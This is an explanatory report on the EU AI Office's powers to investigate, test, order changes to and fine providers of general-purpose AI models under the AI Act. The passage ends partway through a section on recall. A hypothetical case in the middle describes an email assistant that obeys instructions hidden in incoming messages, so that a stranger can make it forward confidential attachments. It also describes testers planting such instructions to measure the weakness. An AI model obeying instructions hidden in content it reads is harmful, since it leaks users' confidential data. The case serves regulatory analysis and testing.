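# The EU AI Office's powers to investigate and sanction providers of general-purpose AI models

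## Background: the model providers, their duties and why the Commission supervises them

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now act through its AI Office to demand documents from these companies, test their models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules had already applied to new models for a year. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

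The rules form part of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026. Most of the Act regulates AI products according to their use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, to uses with little or no risk. Chapter V instead applies to general-purpose AI models themselves, whatever anyone later builds with them, and only the Commission enforces it.

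### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act's amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is one component of such a system and needs others, at least a user interface, before it works as a product. ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

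That definition sets no numerical threshold, which leaves a company with a mid-sized model unsure whether Chapter V applies. The Commission therefore published guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act's key terms and will guide its enforcement.

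A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has another party develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Article 2 covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it. A company that builds a product on a model is a "downstream provider" and is responsible for its own AI system. If the model comes from another company, the downstream provider can expect documentation from that company and can complain to the AI Office about infringements. A downstream provider can also become a model provider itself if it retrains the model heavily. The 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original.

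"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can do this by offering the model through a programming interface, as a download or inside its own chatbot. Each model is placed on the market only once. Most duties start then, and the date affects when the provider must comply. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The scope of this exception became contested in October 2026.

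### Models with systemic risk

The heavier duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 3 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, damage to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

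Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, Article 51 uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue in the notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficiently supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

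The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

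The capability test and the compute threshold can give different results, because the standard for "most advanced" rises each time a better model appears, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An ageing model can therefore remain above the threshold long after its rivals have overtaken it, and an efficiently trained new model can fall below it. The compute threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but cannot know the benchmark scores.

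### What providers have to do

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
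- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for detecting and respecting the reservations by which rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Of these, only the training summary has to be public. The provider keeps the technical documentation until an authority asks for it, so this part of the Act depends heavily on such requests. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from the documentation duties in the first two points. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

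Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, with the same open-source exemption. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and deal with the AI Office in the provider's place if the Office chooses. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must give up the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has someone inside the EU to deal with, even though the most important providers it supervises have their headquarters in the United States or China.

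Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
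- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The terms "adequate" and "state of the art" are open to interpretation, so they give a company little help in planning how to comply. The Commission would also have difficulty enforcing them without more detailed criteria.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code and submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, by the civil-society project CADE. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter covers the documentation duties and includes a standard form for them. The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy: how a provider's web crawlers should behave, how it respects opt-outs, what it does to keep a model from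 reproducing protected works, and how rightsholders can complain. Both chapters concern all providers.

The third chapter, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk and is by far the longest. A signatory writes a framework describing how it will identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks and at what point it would judge a risk unacceptable. It then applies the framework to each model and reports the result to the AI Office. The chapter also sets out specific steps for meeting the duties on incidents and cybersecurity.

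Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the provider does not comply. Under Article 53, providers may "rely on" the Code for this purpose until a European harmonised standard exists. Only such a standard brings a presumption of conformity, under which the authority starts from the assumption that the provider complies. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. The amendment therefore removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the member states' views, and publishes the assessment. A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means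 that it complies.

### The supervisory bodies

The AI Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 of the Act defines it this way and provides that any reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act became law. The Commission takes formal decisions, including fines, and the Office's staff prepare them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

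The scientific panel, made up of 60 experts, advises on testing methods and on which models carry systemic risk. Its members must be independent of any AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the enforcement powers took effect.

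Each member state has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, usually called the AI Board, and one of these representatives chairs it. The AI Office runs the secretariat and attends meetings without a vote. The Board's role is only advisory, which includes advising the Commission on enforcing the model rules and giving opinions on qualified alerts.

Each member state also has at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products already on sale. These authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, though the AI Office supervises some itself, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying model. The national authorities have very little power over the models. They can ask a provider for its technical documentation, and Article 88 lets them request that the Commission use its powers when their own work requires it. They cannot bring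 a case under Chapter V, because the same Article gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as having sole authority over the model rules.

### How the law came to this design

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI by intended purpose, and a model that can draft a contract or write malware has no single purpose. The Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the law, each tried to fill this gap. The Council's version added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added an Article 28b on "foundation models". It placed duties on a model's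 provider before anyone had built a product with the model, and set out those duties in the law itself.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models. In a joint paper, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models, they proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but they could be introduced later if companies broke the code. France and Germany each had a young company developing such models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, and worried about burdening them.

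The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise to the other governments on 28 November in a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note presented the new provisions as "only very limited obligations" supported by codes of practice. Much of its text remained in the final Act, some of it word for word, but several choices that matter to enforcement changed.

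| Point | Compromise of 28 November 2023 | The Act as it now stands |
|---|---|---|
| Computation above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact, which can itself trigger notification | One of the criteria in Annex XIII |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk only |
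| Marking of AI-generated output | A duty of the model's provider | A duty of the AI system's provider (Article 50) |
| Effect of following a code of practice | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission approves the code | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |

The lower compute threshold brought more models under the rules, but moving the evaluation duty spared the smaller ones from it. The loss of the presumption of conformity was probably the most important change for the AI Office, because it left the Office able to challenge a company that had signed the Code.

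The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. It kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, backed them with fines and gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. The three governments had wanted a regime without sanctions. The outcome still partly reflected their position, because a code became the main way to show compliance and the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

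### Why the Commission and not national authorities

EU product law normally relies on national authorities, and the Act keeps that arrangement for most AI systems, so central enforcement for models needed a justification. The Spanish Presidency argued in its note that new rules for models would need "a new more centralised system of oversight" with strong links to the scientific community, and that placing the AI Office inside the Commission would make the best use of resources. It also expected the Office to become an international reference point, as the first body in the world with power to enforce such rules. National supervision of AI systems would continue unchanged, which presumably made the proposal easier for governments to accept.

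The Act's official justification, in *Recital 162*, is that the Commission should hold these powers to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at EU level. *Recital 161* raises a related concern about overlapping competences over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus cited coherence and the reach of such systems when it refined the AI Office's role over them. The Commission also had a precedent to build on, since it already supervised very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022.

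The argument from expertise seems the strongest of these. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and 27 authorities would have competed with one another, and with the AI companies, to hire them. A model is also much the same in every member state, so 27 separate evaluations would mostly repeat one another. Later delays give the argument some indirect support. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a briefing by the Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact. The deadline had been 2 August 2025. These delays concern the supervision of AI systems, and governments might have moved faster if they had been responsible for model providers, but the delays give little reason to think that national enforcement would have been ready on time.

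Supervision by the Commission also has drawbacks. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but Chapter V has no matching clause for the AI Office. The EU treaties oblige the Commission as a whole to be independent of governments, but it is also a political executive with an industrial policy, and the AI Office must promote AI in Europe as well as police it. In 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its lead scientific adviser, with a brief covering both the adoption and the testing of general-purpose models. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and a dispute with a large American provider can become a trade matter.

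Because only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, enforcement also depends on the capacity of its AI Office. If a national authority is slow to act against an unsafe AI system, the authority in another member state can restrict the system on its own market, but no other authority can enforce the rules for models if the AI Office is slow. Article 64 requires adequate resources for the AI Office, and in 2026 the legislators added, in recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus, that these should include enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

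## The 2024 Act: how the Commission can demand information and test a model

The Commission's powers to investigate model providers are in Articles 88 to 92 of the AI Act, and their wording has not changed since 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Articles 77 and 95. The Omnibus did add investigative powers, but they concern AI systems.

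The Commission needs no formal step to begin an investigation. The Procedural Regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), confirms that the Commission may use these powers before it opens proceedings for a fine, and the Commission can stop at any point. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as an escalating sequence in which the Commission asks for information, then evaluates the model, then requests changes. Most cases would probably follow that order, but the Act allows one exception, for investigations of systemic risk, where the Commission can test a model without first asking for documents.

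### What can start a case

The AI Office can start a case on its own initiative. Article 89 allows it to take "the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply, but does not list them. They presumably include reading the training summaries that providers publish and the safety reports that signatories of the Code of Practice submit, and trying out a model as any customer could. Monitoring under Article 89 does not oblige providers to answer questions, so the Commission must use Article 91 to require answers.

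Article 89 still lists adherence to "approved codes of practice" among the things to monitor, although the Digital Omnibus abolished formal approval. The word "approved" probably matters little, because the Article covers compliance with the whole Act and gives codes only as an example.

#### Complaints

Under Article 89, a complaint from a downstream provider must identify the model provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts, cite the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the provider has infringed them. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints two days before its powers took effect. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company completes and signs a form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and sends the form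 by email. The company cannot complain anonymously, but the Commission treats complaints as confidential.

The channel accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55, although the Act gives a broader right to allege "an infringement of this Regulation". Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, but a company that suspects a provider of failing to do so would have to present its complaint as one about Articles 53 to 55.

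Most other people have no comparable right. Article 85 lets anyone complain about an infringement to a national market surveillance authority, but those authorities cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about the AI systems that the Commission supervises itself, but is not meant for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes that a provider ignored her opt-out from text and data mining can still write to the AI Office, which can take up the matter on its own initiative, but the Act gives her no standing as a complainant. Insiders are better placed, because the Commission has an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to those who report infringements of the Act.

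#### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, which is a low standard of proof. However, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of all members to support an alert, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. If three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence.

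The alert must contain at least the provider's point of contact, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for sending it. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw the alert.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use any of its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the decision can take longer than two weeks. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures. If it decides against acting, it closes the alert. The European Commission's 2025 regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests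 for information, but not when it closes an alert. The Office could therefore dismiss a warning from most of the panel without explanation, though that decision would be hard to defend if the risk later materialised.

The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could not send any alerts before that summer.

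#### Requests from national authorities

National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission for help in two ways. One is the general request under Article 88, which must be necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work and which the Commission can decline.

Article 75(3) is narrower but gives the authority more. It applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, because it cannot get information about the underlying model "despite having made all appropriate efforts". In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the AI Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can use this information in its own case against the AI system, and the Office may notice something in it that leads it to investigate the model's provider.

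### Article 91: demanding documents and answers

The Commission's basic tool is the information request. Under the text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as the technical description of the model and its test results. It may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

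The necessity test applies only to the additional information. The Commission does not need to justify a request for the documentation, because the provider has to keep it ready anyway. If an open-source provider is exempt from the documentation duties, the Commission would have to justify each question to it as necessary. Under Article 78, authorities may in any case request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must protect it and delete it once they no longer need it.

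Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without suspecting an infringement. It can send the same questions to every provider as a routine check, or question a single company after an incident. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories of the Code of Practice, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests and must supply more detail. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed.

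#### What a request must contain and who must answer

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum period for answering, so the Commission can allow a few days for a single document or several weeks for a long questionnaire.

The provider or its representative in the EU must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes must answer on its behalf. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

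When the AI Office asks for information about an AI system, it must choose between a simple request, which the company may ignore, and a binding decision, which must mention the right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction. It says the provider "shall supply" the information and does not mention the Court. It also contains no procedure for contesting a request before the deadline. A provider that considers a request excessive could negotiate, or refuse and defend the refusal if the Commission tries to fine it.

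#### Structured dialogue

Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act does not define the term further, and the word "may" leaves the choice to the Office, so a provider cannot insist on talks first. A dialogue can save time by showing which documents exist and what the company calls them. It can also delay a case, because the duty to supply information arises only with the formal request, and a provider that gives vague answers in the dialogue does not breach Article 91.

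According to an FAQ by the European Commission, the AI Office began such talks in August 2025, holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expected these talks to continue and intensify after August 2026, and planned to reserve its formal powers for cases where voluntary discussions fall short. The Commission can change this policy, and the Act also allows it to start with a formal request.

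#### Requests on behalf of the scientific panel

The scientific panel can ask the Commission to question a provider, but cannot do so directly. Under Article 91, the panel's request must be "duly substantiated", and access to the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. The article cites Article 68(2) for these tasks, but that paragraph contains the criteria for choosing the panel's members. This looks like a drafting error, and the 2025 regulation on the panel cites Article 68(3) instead.

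The panel member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, makes the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 members if all 60 seats are filled) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task needs. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks of the complete request, and must weigh the provider's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

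If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors appointed for the task may see it, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. These rules make it unlikely that a provider's secrets will circulate among 60 outside experts, but most of the experts would vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence.

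### Article 92: testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 to find out how it behaves, beyond what the provider reports in documents. It can do this on either of two grounds.

The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This implies that the Commission must first have sent at least one formal request, and that an informal dialogue would not be enough. Because the condition concerns the information gathered, a provider that cooperates fully can still face an evaluation if its documents do not settle the question. The Act does not specify how many follow-up requests the Commission must make first, so a provider that wants to avoid testing could argue that one more would have been enough.

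The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can do this only for models with systemic risk, but it needs neither an earlier information request nor a suspected infringement. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds "in particular following a qualified alert". Christoph presents the alert as the condition for such an evaluation, but "in particular" makes it only one possible reason. The Office could also act on a serious incident report or published research.

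The two grounds leave a gap when the scientific panel sends an alert about a model not classified as having systemic risk. The panel can send an alert about any general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk, including one below the compute threshold. Before testing such a model, the Commission would have to either designate it as having systemic risk or request information from the provider and find the answers insufficient. Either step would delay testing when the panel has just warned of a danger.

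#### The AI Board and the experts

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model on either ground, and Article 92 makes no exception for urgent cases. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but 27 governments learn through the consultation that the Commission is about to test a particular company's model.

The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, including members of the scientific panel. Outside experts must meet the same criteria as the panel's members. The Procedural Regulation sets detailed rules for choosing them. If an appointed panel member might have a conflict of interest in their current work for the panel, the Commission must give that work to someone else.

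#### Access to the model

The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send instructions to another. With API access, testers can automatically put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers. This shows how the model behaves for customers, but if the provider has placed filters between customers and the model, the tests measure the model and the filters together. Source code, the program text that the provider's engineers wrote, can show how such filters work and when they apply. Article 92 does not mention the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, but the Procedural Regulation later added them to the list of what access may include.

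The Act protects the source code of general-purpose AI models less strongly than that of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74, a national authority can see the code of a high-risk system only if this is necessary to assess the system and the authority has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Article 92 does not require the Commission to try other tests first, so it could in principle ask for a model's source code at the start of an evaluation, although the general rule in Article 78 would still require it to show that it strictly needed the code.

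A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Unlike an information request, it must also give reasons. The same people who have to answer an information request must provide the access.

Under the Act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access to a model, to gather more information about the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other procedures for reducing them. Testers who know what the provider has already tried can concentrate on what it has missed.

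### A hypothetical case

Suppose a software company in Ghent sells law firms an assistant that reads their email and drafts replies. The assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, which a provider outside the EU released in March 2026. The company discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, so a stranger can make it forward confidential attachments. The provider's documentation describes the model as resistant to such attacks, but the provider gives no details when the company asks for them.

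1. The firm complains to the AI Office. The legal test is whether it is a downstream provider and has given reasons for alleging an infringement. It is one, because it sells an AI system built on the model. Its customers, the law firms, only use the system and could not complain under Article 89. The complaint alleges that the provider misinformed the companies that build on its model, contrary to Article 53, and did not test the model properly, contrary to Article 55.

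2. The AI Office talks to the provider. It can do this without meeting any legal test, and it can also skip the step. The provider replies that its tests were thorough.

3. The Commission sends an information request. It can demand the test reports without further justification, because they belong to the documentation under Articles 53 and 55. It also asks for the records of individual attacks and for the date on which the provider first learned of the weakness. Here the test is whether the information is necessary to assess compliance, and both items probably pass. A question about the provider's plans for its next product would probably fail.

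4. The provider sends a summary, according to which the model resisted 98% of attacks, and explains that it did not keep the individual records. The AI Office must now judge whether this information is insufficient. The summary does not show whether any of the attacks used instructions hidden in emails, so the Office has a good argument that it is. A cautious official might send one follow-up question first, to leave the provider less room to object.

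5. The Office consults the AI Board, as Article 92 requires. It needs the Board's opinion but not its consent.

6. The Commission requests access to the model by a formal decision, giving its reasons and a deadline. The access must serve the purpose of the evaluation, which in this case is to check the provider's compliance. Access through an API, with the provider's filters switched on and then off, would probably be enough. The Commission would find it harder to justify a demand for all the source code.

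7. Independent experts hide instructions in several thousand test emails and count how often the model obeys. If it does so in a third of cases, the Commission has strong evidence that the documentation misled downstream companies. Whether the provider also breached Article 55 is less certain. That Article requires adversarial testing in order to find and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission would have to show that the weakness could cause harm on a large scale across many products, beyond the leaks at a few law firms.

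If 31 members of the scientific panel had sent an alert about the same weakness, the AI Office could have skipped steps 1 to 4. It could have informed and consulted the Board and asked for access on the ground that it was investigating a systemic risk. If the model had no systemic risk, the Office would have had to follow the longer route, and the evaluation could have tested compliance with Article 53 but not with Article 55.

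### What the Articles do not provide

Articles 88 to 94, which form one section of the Act, give the Commission no power to enter a provider's premises, copy its files or question its staff. Article 94 adopts only Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which covers companies' procedural rights, and not Article 14, which contains the powers of inspection. The legislators included inspections in the powers over AI systems that they gave the AI Office in 2026, so their absence from the model rules is unlikely to be an oversight. In a case about a model, the Commission must rely on its own tests and on what the provider hands over.

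These Articles also do not let the Commission order a provider to preserve evidence. In the hypothetical case, the provider had not kept its test records, and a provider that expects an investigation might be tempted to delete them. The amended Act lets the AI Office order a company to retain data for AI systems, but for models the Commission would have to argue that the records were part of the documentation the provider must already keep.

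Information requests under Article 91 bind only the provider and its representative. A cloud company that hosted the training run, or an outside laboratory that tested the model before release, has no duty to answer under that Article. The Commission can ask them to help voluntarily, but confidentiality agreements with the provider may prevent them from doing so.

These Articles do not require a provider to obtain approval before it releases a model. A provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The AI Office can use its powers soon after release, and in October 2026 a dispute arose over whether it can use them earlier. Articles 88 to 94 also do not provide for interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission included interim measures in the Procedural Regulation.

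The Act sets no deadline for dealing with a downstream provider's complaint. The Procedural Regulation gives complainants a right to comment before the Commission closes a case, but only if their complaint led the Commission to open fining proceedings. Articles 88 to 92 also do not require the Commission to publish its information requests or the results of its evaluations. A company that builds on a model may therefore never learn that the Commission has tested the model, or what the tests found.

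## The 2024 Act: how the Commission can order changes, remove a model and fine

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures from a provider, ranging from correcting a document to removing its model from the EU market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider. It can request a measure without imposing a fine, and it can fine a provider for an infringement that has already ended. The official text of the Digital Omnibus left the wording of both Articles unchanged.

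A request from the Commission under Article 93 is in practice an order. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, notes that a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure can be fined under Article 101.

However, the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself. Article 93 applies only to providers, not to the cloud companies, app stores or internet providers through which a model reaches its users. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that coercive measures on national territory still involve the national authorities. If a provider outside the EU ignored a request to withdraw its model, the Commission could fine the company but would need the member states' help to block access to the model.

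### The measures in Article 93

#### Complying with Articles 53 and 54

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to take "appropriate measures to comply with the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54". These articles require model providers in general to document their models, have a copyright policy, publish a training summary and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. The Commission could have a provider rewrite a training summary that is too vague, or change a web crawler that ignores opt-outs. In the Ghent example, it could tell the provider to correct the documentation that described the model as resistant to hidden instructions.

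The provision does not name Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The text of Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, describes these duties as additional to those in Articles 53 and 54, so the Commission cannot easily treat them as part of those Articles. Recital 164, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, supports a broader reading because it refers to enforcing "the obligations" through requests for measures, without limiting them to particular Articles. But the Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the wording of a provision. A provider ordered under this provision to repeat its adversarial tests would therefore have a good argument for refusing.

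How much this matters depends on the duty. If a provider has not tested its model properly, the Commission can test the model itself and fine the provider. If a provider has hidden a serious incident, the Commission can demand the facts through an information request. Poor cybersecurity is harder to deal with. The Commission can fine the provider for it, but can request better protection as a mitigation measure only if an evaluation has first raised serious concern about a systemic risk. A fine may well persuade the provider to improve its security, but does not oblige it to take any particular step.

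#### Reducing a systemic risk

The Commission may request mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The word "concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove that harm will occur, but "substantiated" presumably means that it needs evidence that the provider's own experts could check and dispute.

That evidence has to come from an Article 92 evaluation. A university's published tests or the provider's own safety report could give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model, but cannot replace the evaluation. So the AI Office must consult the AI Board, obtain access and run its tests before it can order any mitigation, even if everyone involved already agrees the danger is real.

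The Commission can require safeguards even if the provider has not infringed the Act. A provider that has followed the Code of Practice closely might still have to add them if tests reveal a danger that nobody had foreseen. Similarly, under Article 82, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, a national authority can demand action on a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

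Article 93 does not list mitigation measures. They could include stronger filters, further training to make the model refuse certain requests, closer checks on customers or better protection of the weights.

#### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The Commission may also ask a provider to limit the supply of its model in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model altogether. The only condition is the general one at the start of Article 93, that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Taken literally, the article could allow the Commission to have a model withdrawn without testing it or finding an infringement.

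Christoph reads the Article more narrowly. In his reading, the Commission can request measures once it has identified non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, and removal is the most extreme of them. A court seems more likely to accept this narrower reading, because the EU's principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves its aim. The Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model because of a late training summary, for example.

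Unlike the rules for AI systems, Article 93 sets no deadline and no sequence of steps. Under Article 79, which covers AI systems, a national authority evaluates the system and, if it finds an infringement, gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or prohibits the system.

Because the removal power does not refer to particular duties, the Commission can also use it for breaches of Article 55. Oddly, the Commission can ask a provider to stop supplying a model but apparently cannot order it to repeat inadequate safety tests. The Commission might argue that the power to restrict a model includes the power to restrict it until the provider has completed the tests. This would largely make up for the missing power to order tests, but the Commission would be threatening a company's access to the EU market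 to get what a simple order could have achieved.

### What recall can mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, withdrawal means any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure aiming at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers (the organisations using it) already have. Both terms come from the law on physical products, where a shop takes unsold toasters off its shelves and customers return the ones they bought. For a model, their meaning depends mainly on who holds the weights.

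#### Models that run on the provider's servers

If a provider offers its model only online, customers never hold a copy, so they have nothing to return. The provider can withdraw and recall the model at the same time by switching off access for EU customers.

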